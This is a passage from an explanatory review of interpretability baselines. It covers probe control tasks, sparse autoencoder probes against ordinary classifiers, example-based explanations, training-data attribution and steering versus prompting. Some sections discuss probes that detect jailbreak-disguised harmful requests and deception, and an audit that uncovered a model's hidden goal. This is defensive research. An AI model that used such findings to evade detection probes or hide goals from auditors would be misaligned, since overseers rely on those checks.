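Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 on the random one. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Compressing the activations to ten numbers made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

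Researchers can't choose a probe by selectivity alone. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, while the simplest probe scored 89.0% but was more selective. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might choose the more complex probe for this task, because some of the information may not be available in a simpler form.

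Control tasks can also change how layers compare. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained layer on top of its word embeddings. The small gap between the last two suggested that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but the gap in selectivity was much larger, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words, and so must have used something that ELMo had learned.

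The method also has a problem, because a probe's control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in these figures gives control scores of 75.7% on the untrained layer, 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, even though the probe was the same each time.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with a probe that uses prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although an earlier test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels measure only the probe, because activations that make words easy to recognise help with any task that assigns labels by word, including a random one.

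### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They defined probing as estimating how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average error in bits can't be lower than H(T | R), so a weak probe underestimates the information the activations carry about the label. The most accurate probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations.

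The argument implies that a perfect probe would find exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar in BERT's activations as in the plain text. A network can't add information that wasn't in the sentence, and it can't lose any as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. The same would hold for most untrained networks, so the probe's score would depend on the language and not on what BERT had learned.

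Real probes aren't perfect, so Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, a simple baseline that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of 11 languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. On grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all 11, but by about 12% at most.

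In theory, BERT's activations contain all the information that fastText's embeddings do, so probes on BERT should never do worse than probes on fastText. They did worse in six languages, so they had failed to extract some of the information. Even these powerful probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers define ease of extraction and study it directly.

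Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure it. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

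bits = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

Here t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label. A label takes one bit if that probability was 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if it was 0.99. The message is therefore short if the activations make a property easy to learn from a few examples, and longer if the probe has to memorise each word separately, even when the final accuracy is the same.

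Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the two-layer probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on the real one, so its selectivity was negative. But the control task's random labels took 302 kilobits to send, while the real labels took 173. On ELMo's first layer, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. They also tried ten versions of the probe on the embeddings. Eight were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the real labels took fewer bits to send in all ten.

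Message length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On another set of part-of-speech labels, a probe scored 97.8% on trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings. The message was 294 kilobits long for the random version and 192 for the trained one. A probe can still memorise labels under this measure, but memorising makes the message longer. The result still depends on the kind of probe used.

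*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the network and randomising the labels are equivalent controls when researchers measure information instead of accuracy. The choice between them may therefore matter less than it seems.

### Controls for newer probes

Control tasks are still a standard check, but their usefulness depends on how the random labels are assigned. Barez and colleagues describe them simply as giving random labels to inputs. If every example got its own random label, even a probe with unlimited memory could only guess on new examples, and every probe would look selective. Hewitt and Liang's version can expose memorising because the same words appear again in the test sentences with the same labels.

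*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in activations from one point in the reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early points, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls in all 50 cases, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average gap was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

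A probe that passes these controls may still detect information the model is not using at that moment. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a model work step by step through nested logic problems, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Linear probes could detect the result of a step long after the model had finished that step.

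Chun and colleagues also used a measure that needs no trained probe. It is based on how many random dimensions of the activations are enough to separate the true cases from the false ones, and it is higher when fewer are needed. For each step, the measure rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell back, and rose again when a later step needed that result. This timing suggests that the model prepares information for use and then stores it in a less accessible form. The timing alone doesn't prove that the model uses the information at the peaks, but probe accuracy stayed steady and didn't show the peaks at all.

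### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

Probes also serve as a rival for other methods to beat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with classification, a practical task with clear right answers. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page.

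Their main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on those. They called this an SAE probe. They compared it with five classifiers trained on the ordinary activations:

- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
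- logistic regression on a few directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose each classifier's settings from ten options. They expected the SAE probes to lose when clean data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations. They hoped SAEs would help under harder conditions, where a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts might be less easily misled.

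| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average benefit |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average benefit |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average benefit |
| Shift | Test examples altered, for instance by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

To measure the benefit, they imagined a researcher with a quiver of arrows, where each arrow is a classification method. The researcher tries every method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then scores it on separate test data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this procedure once with the five ordinary classifiers and once with the SAE probes added. The benefit of SAEs is the difference:

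benefit = test AUROC of the pick with SAE probes − test AUROC of the pick without them

This procedure tests whether SAEs are worth adding to a researcher's existing methods, so SAE probes could be useful even if they won on only a few datasets. It also prevents anyone from choosing the winner by its test score. Adding SAE probes can lower performance, because one that scored well on the validation data by chance can replace a better classifier. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

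Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one will do well by chance. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe also did worse on average. For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression instead of using the quiver.

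The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail under distribution shift. One latent almost perfectly identified English sentences containing the phrase, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. Across translations of the phrase itself, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Describing the latent as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden this limit.

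### SAE advantages that disappeared

Several results initially favoured SAEs. The first concerned information spread over a whole text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the baselines still used only the last token.

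The Anthropic researchers had applied max-pooling to their baseline too, by taking the highest value of each individual activation. This works badly, because a single activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better equivalent with two learned directions, q and v:

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

xₜ is the list of activations at token t. The direction q determines how much each token counts, with weights that sum to 1, and v reads the property from each token. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With either sample size, the percentages differ by only a handful of datasets.

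The second apparent advantage was finding mistakes in data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the result differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. But logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels also flagged mislabelled sentences, and the tobacco example ranked near the top with both methods.

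SAEs also revealed a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. The AI texts ended with a full stop more often, so a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation, so the probe would have revealed the same shortcut.

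SAEs kept some advantages. On the mislabeled sentences, the single grammar latent was more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because one latent has little capacity to learn the labeling errors. Existing descriptions of latents also make such errors quicker to notice. An SAE probe separates the latents it uses, whereas an ordinary probe may show only the most important pattern.

Other researchers have reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these results need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' findings, because the studies differ in their activations, latents, classifiers and baselines. It warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since both sides tried pooling. One of the studies in which SAE probes beat baselines also converted each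 latent's activity to on or off, but this made SAE probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

### One layer for every task

A commenter on the researchers' online summary objected to using one layer for all 113 tasks. A model may represent a concept with a few clear directions at one layer and only indirectly at another. If the chosen layer is bad for a task, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals, while an SAE probe limited to a few latents can't. The commenter suggested adding versions of each method at several layers to the set being tested.

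Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 after finding that the baselines did best there, which strengthens the objection. They replied that the choice could in principle favour ordinary probes somewhat, but that they would be surprised if it made a big difference. Their main results also held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, but there too they used the layer where the baselines did best. They also picked the SAE settings partly by looking at test scores, which slightly favoured the SAEs. These experiments don't show how much the fixed layer matters.

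### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a task closer to AI safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. A detector must catch such requests even when they use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It must also avoid flagging harmless requests that contain alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

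The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which used different jailbreaks and different harmless disguises. For example, the training prompts included word-counting requests, while the test prompts included requests to repeat a text in capitals.

Smith and colleagues expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar prompts but thought SAE probes might do better on new ones. An ordinary probe can learn any coincidental pattern in the training data, while an SAE probe that uses only a few latents might have to rely on the relevant concepts.

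The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the prompts from other sources. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the prompts from other sources. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

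One cause was information lost by the SAE. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe didn't have to choose a few latents. On familiar prompts, it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. After the extra training on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

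The baseline scored 0.999, so this test could hardly have shown that SAEs were better, although it could show that they were worse. The linear probe had also benefited from the SAEs. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. They then removed such differences, which an ordinary probe would probably have learned to exploit.

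Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. They said their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had found similar losses on other tasks, including a group that compared deception probes. They planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour and faulty data, and to work more on other topics, such as differences between models and model organisms of deception. Researchers still disagree about what these losses imply for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.

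### When the right concepts are known

With a real language model, an SAE probe could do worse than the baseline because the SAE failed to find the model's concepts or because the model has no neat concept that matches the label. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for harmful intent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ruled out the second explanation by building artificial activations in which every label corresponds to a known feature.

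Logistic regression probes, one trained for each of the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The information was therefore available in a simple linear form, but the SAEs did not fully isolate it. The probes had a large advantage, however, because they trained on about 1.6 million activations with perfect labels, while the SAEs learned their latents without labels. Few researchers have such labels for a concept like deception.

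*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar gap on real data, in a network that analyses signals from neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. A linear probe predicted errors in the network's estimates of direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that task. The SAE did better against principal component analysis, another method that needs no labels. Both found a pattern related to the quality and brightness of the signal, but the SAE had separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity, which principal component analysis combined into one direction.

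## Showing examples instead of explanations

Researchers write descriptions of latents and draw saliency maps to help people predict what a model will do, but people can often predict a lot from examples alone. To use examples as a baseline, researchers show one group inputs with the model's responses and another group the explanation. Both groups then predict the model's responses to new inputs. If the groups do equally well, the explanation was no more useful for this task than a few examples. A program can also make the predictions, for instance by copying the model's output on the most similar known input.

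### Synthetic images and photos

Feature visualisation is a popular way to explain a single unit of an image classifier. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit more active. The results tend to look noisy, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural. Supporters argued that the method isolates what causes a unit to respond. This is harder with photos, because a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face.

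Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used photos as the baseline in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photos. The participant then chose which of two new photos activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

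The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photos. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photos. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider (72% against 91%), and experts did no better than lay people.

The photos may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photos that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a good defence of the test, but it leaves open whether either kind of image shows people what causes the response.

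Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of a photo with a plain square. Participants saw two copies of the photo with the square in different places and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce its activation most. A separate group of 50 people saw each kind of reference image.

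Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photos and other alternatives. With no reference images, they still scored 60%, because the photos they were judging give clues. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%. Participants with synthetic images beat guessing by 17 points but beat that rule, which ignores the unit, by only 4, so the images look much less useful when the rule is the baseline.

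*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original test to 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants did better with photos than with synthetic images on every network tested with both. They scored about 80% with photos, and larger or newer networks were no easier to understand.

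They then made the task slightly harder on two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photos with photos from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply when people were shown photos as examples, and almost to chance when they were shown synthetic images. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but understood much less about its behaviour on other images.

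### Nearest neighbours and heatmaps

Examples can also help people check a classifier's answers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels, while others also saw the photo's three nearest neighbours, the training photos with that label whose activations were most similar to the new photo's.

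Everyone had also seen three random photos of the labelled class, so any advantage of the nearest neighbours would not come just from learning what, say, a lorikeet looks like.

The heatmaps came from three methods. The first, GradCAM, had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The second, extremal perturbation, searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. The third, a baseline, is a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object without access to the classifier.

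| Aid | Accuracy on varied photos | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM's maps depend on what the classifier learned, but they helped people no more than maps made without the classifier. Nearest neighbours helped the most on varied photos. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, nearest neighbours also beat GradCAM, 76.7% to 68.0%.

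Nearest neighbours made people less accurate on dog breeds. The classifier often confused similar breeds, and someone who didn't know dogs well could mistake photos of the wrong breed for confirmation.

These scores come from a deliberately difficult set of photos. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of them, including a third that Nguyen and colleagues had subtly altered to fool it. Rejecting every label would therefore score about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs. When they left out the altered photos and weighted the rest by how common each kind was, people shown nearest neighbours scored 82.9% on dogs. Accepting every label above a set confidence level scored 81.1%, and all the other groups scored lower.

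### Descriptions of latents and the texts behind them

A language model's description of an SAE latent may make the pattern clearer than the texts that activate the latent do, but it can also be wrong. To compare the two directly, researchers could give one model the description and another the activating texts, then test how well each model predicts the latent's activity on new texts.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring latents from example texts alone, because choices made in writing explanations can affect the scores. One of its tests is intruder detection, in which a judge has to find the one text that doesn't activate the latent among several that do. Success suggests that the activating texts share something recognisable, whether or not a model can describe it.

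Another way to test a description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, an online collection of latents and their descriptions. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit this description did not activate it at all. Texts based on a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its typical code, activated it strongly. Another latent supposedly responded to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were chosen to show the new method's strengths, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are.

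*SAGE* (2025) makes this kind of checking part of the search for a description. An AI agent proposes several explanations, tests them on the SAE and revises them. This especially helps with latents that respond to several unrelated patterns, because a single attempt at a description can miss some of them.

Raw examples can mislead people too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined a neuron whose most activating sentences in one dataset strongly suggested that it responded to song titles. In another dataset, made up of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the most activating sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Some sentences will always activate a neuron more than others do, so a reader who sees only the top ones from one dataset can easily find a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere.

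More varied examples make this mistake less likely. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the top texts for a latent are often so similar that a model describes only their shared wording, so it adds five random activating texts to the top five. Examples that don't activate a unit also help. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people tended to do better when they saw the least activating images alongside the most activating ones.

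### Tracing an output to its training data

If a chatbot repeats a false claim, its developers may want to find the training documents that taught it the claim. *Influence functions* estimate how the model's loss on an output would change if the developers removed one training example and retrained the model. (The loss is lower when the model gives the output a higher probability.) Retraining once for every document would cost far too much, so the method uses an approximation:

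change in loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

Here n is the number of training examples, and each ∇L is a gradient, which shows how a loss changes as the model's parameters change. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The last two terms, divided by n, estimate how the parameters would change if the example were left out of training. Multiplying by the first gradient converts this into a change in the loss on the output. A positive result means the example made the output more likely.

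Suppose a model has a single parameter, equal to the average of its training data. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the parameter is 3. Removing the 6 would lower it to 2, but the approximation predicts 2.25. The error shrinks as the dataset grows.

The formula has more serious problems when applied to language models. It assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and inverting the full Hessian of a large model is impractical. Researchers therefore use simplified versions. The simplest leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are.

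An alternative that takes less compute is to search for training documents that resemble the output. BM25, a keyword formula used in search engines, compares words and doesn't use the model. Embedding search represents each text as a list of numbers, such as the model's own activations, and compares the lists.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) compared the three approaches on mT5, a Google language model. They trained it further on sentences expressing known facts, then tested how highly each method ranked the sentences that expressed a given fact. On a scale where 100 means always ranking a correct sentence first, BM25 scored 77.6, compared with 62.4 for the best gradient method, 64.3 for the best embedding method and 67.7 for the best combination of the two. BM25 scored highest without any tuning,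 even though the other methods were tuned and only had to rank a short list that included all the correct sentences.

This test suited BM25 because sentences about the same fact tend to share names. Akyürek and colleagues also invented facts about numbered entities and varied the wording, for example by switching between Arabic and Roman numerals. Gradients scored 100 on these facts, embeddings 99.6 and BM25 87.7.

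Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced the overlap in real text by changing names in the training documents, such as Microsoft to Google, so that the documents taught false facts. The table shows the share of relevant documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Embedding search | 0.376 | 0.625 |
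| Gradient similarity | 0.493 | 0.626 |

Gradients clearly beat BM25 on both models, but on the larger one they were no better than embedding search. When Jiao and colleagues used the methods to choose training data for three tasks, gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection on every task. A weighted form of embedding search matched or beat random selection on all three and used about half as much compute as gradients.

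Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods fail. They taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

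The usual loss caused part of the problem because it multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact and p is 0.99, the token that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. The usual methods also average over the whole document, so irrelevant tokens outweigh the few that matter.

Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test of plain gradient similarity, the two changes together raised the share of relevant documents found from 0.01 to 1.00, while either alone raised it to only about a third. BM25's lead in such tests therefore came partly from fixable flaws in the gradient methods. Its success had shown that those methods were missing clear evidence in the text.

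### Similar text is not always the cause

A document can state a fact without being the reason a model outputs it. The model may have learned the fact earlier, or inferred that Obama was born in Hawaii from a document that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. BM25 would return the same documents for a network with random weights, so its results can't show what a particular model learned from them.

*LoRIF* (2026) describes a more direct test. The model trains for one more step on the documents a method picked out, and researchers check whether the output becomes more likely. On OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, embedding search found documents that looked relevant, but training on them had much less effect than training on the documents gradient methods found.

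Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself". This let them check that a model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences before testing whether influence functions could find the sentences. The sentences that influence functions picked were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

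Even a perfect estimate of one example's influence can mislead. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, although removing all 50 would make the model lose that fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the effect of removing one example depends heavily on randomness in retraining.

Methods that score equally well may also pick different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and found little agreement among rankings based on gradients, activations, separate embedding models and shared words. So an influence function that ties with BM25 isn't necessarily just measuring word overlap.

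*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model that can list the training texts it represents as most similar to its output. The paper explicitly does not claim that those texts influenced the output. Such a list can still give an investigator useful leads, and semantic search of training data has helped auditors uncover a model's hidden goal.

Deleting training documents because they look similar to harmful examples is risky. Jiao and colleagues tested whether embedding search could find harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the larger Llama model, it scored 0.989 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.585 when the data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the harmful examples in style. WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content, scored about 0.82 in both cases. A developer who cleaned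 the data with embedding search could delete many of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

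## Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines for steering

In 2024 Templeton and her colleagues made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers by amplifying the latent for the bridge. They did not compare this with telling Claude to mention the bridge. Researchers have since run such comparisons on hundreds of concepts, and prompting has outperformed most steering methods.

### Four ways to change what a model writes

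To steer with an SAE latent, a researcher takes the latent's direction d from the decoder and adds it to the activations x at one layer:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. A variant called clamping fixes the latent's activation at α. If the activation was z, this adds (α − z)d, so tokens on which the latent is already active change less.

The direction for steering the medical chatbot was a difference-in-means vector, which comes from labelled texts instead of an SAE:

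w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in texts about baseball and (1, 1) in other texts. Then w is (2, 0), and adding αw raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Early versions of the method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over many examples makes the vector more robust, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

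Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the researcher keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W. A matrix with 2,304 rows and columns has about 5.3 million weights, but a LoRA of rank 4 has only 18,432 numbers to train. Training makes the model more likely to write example responses that contain the concept.

Prompting needs no training or access to the model's internals. The user puts an instruction such as "always work baseball into your answer" before the request.

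### How AxBench scores an answer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared 12 ways of steering on two Google chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". For each concept, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and Gemma wrote another 72 without it. These examples cost less than a cent per concept.

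Each method then had to work the concept into Gemma's answers to 10 ordinary requests. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the requests and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o mini also wrote the steering prompts and acted as judge. It rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well the answer included the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

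score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, gives examples of steered outputs and their scores. With a latent for alcohol amplified, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency. With a latent for China amplified, Gemma answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0.

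An unsteered model would score close to 0, because its answers rarely contain the concept. The judge also makes mistakes. For example, the judge gave 0 for the concept when a latent for cavalry made Gemma write about a hungry horse. But in a check with five people, the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the correlation among the people's own ratings (0.57).

### Steering and detection give different rankings

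Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
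| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

LoReFT fine-tunes a model by learning edits to its activations instead of its weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, but they tried it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

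Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's score fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52.

Difference-in-means had the highest average detection score, but was statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. A classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. A language model instructed to include the concept had written the positive examples, so their vocabulary often revealed the label. This test is therefore weak evidence that reading activations adds much.

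The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. A probe's weights only have to separate two kinds of text, and they may do this partly by cancelling out unrelated activity, so adding them to the activations won't necessarily make the model write about the concept.

AxBench took every concept from the description of a real SAE latent. This gave SAEs an advantage, since in theory they always had a suitable direction. But these descriptions can be wrong, as the latent for the word "Hates" in film titles showed. Such errors did little harm to the trained methods, which learned from texts written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' low score.

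### The case for SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that users had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each latent and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent, and predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that makes scores for common and rare tags comparable.

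Next they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents that looked unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best latent-tag matches. For each match, they clamped the latent at 20 strengths and generated answers to 20 requests at each strength. They used some requests to choose the strength and others to score it.

On several forums, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results close to the low ones in AxBench. This suggests most of the improvement came from the new way of choosing and labelling latents, not from a change in the scoring. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, but it also worked on a second layer that they hadn't used for tuning.

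Despite its subtitle, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, the paper describes SAEs as "still not fully competitive with prompting". Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow.

### Better steering or an easier comparison?

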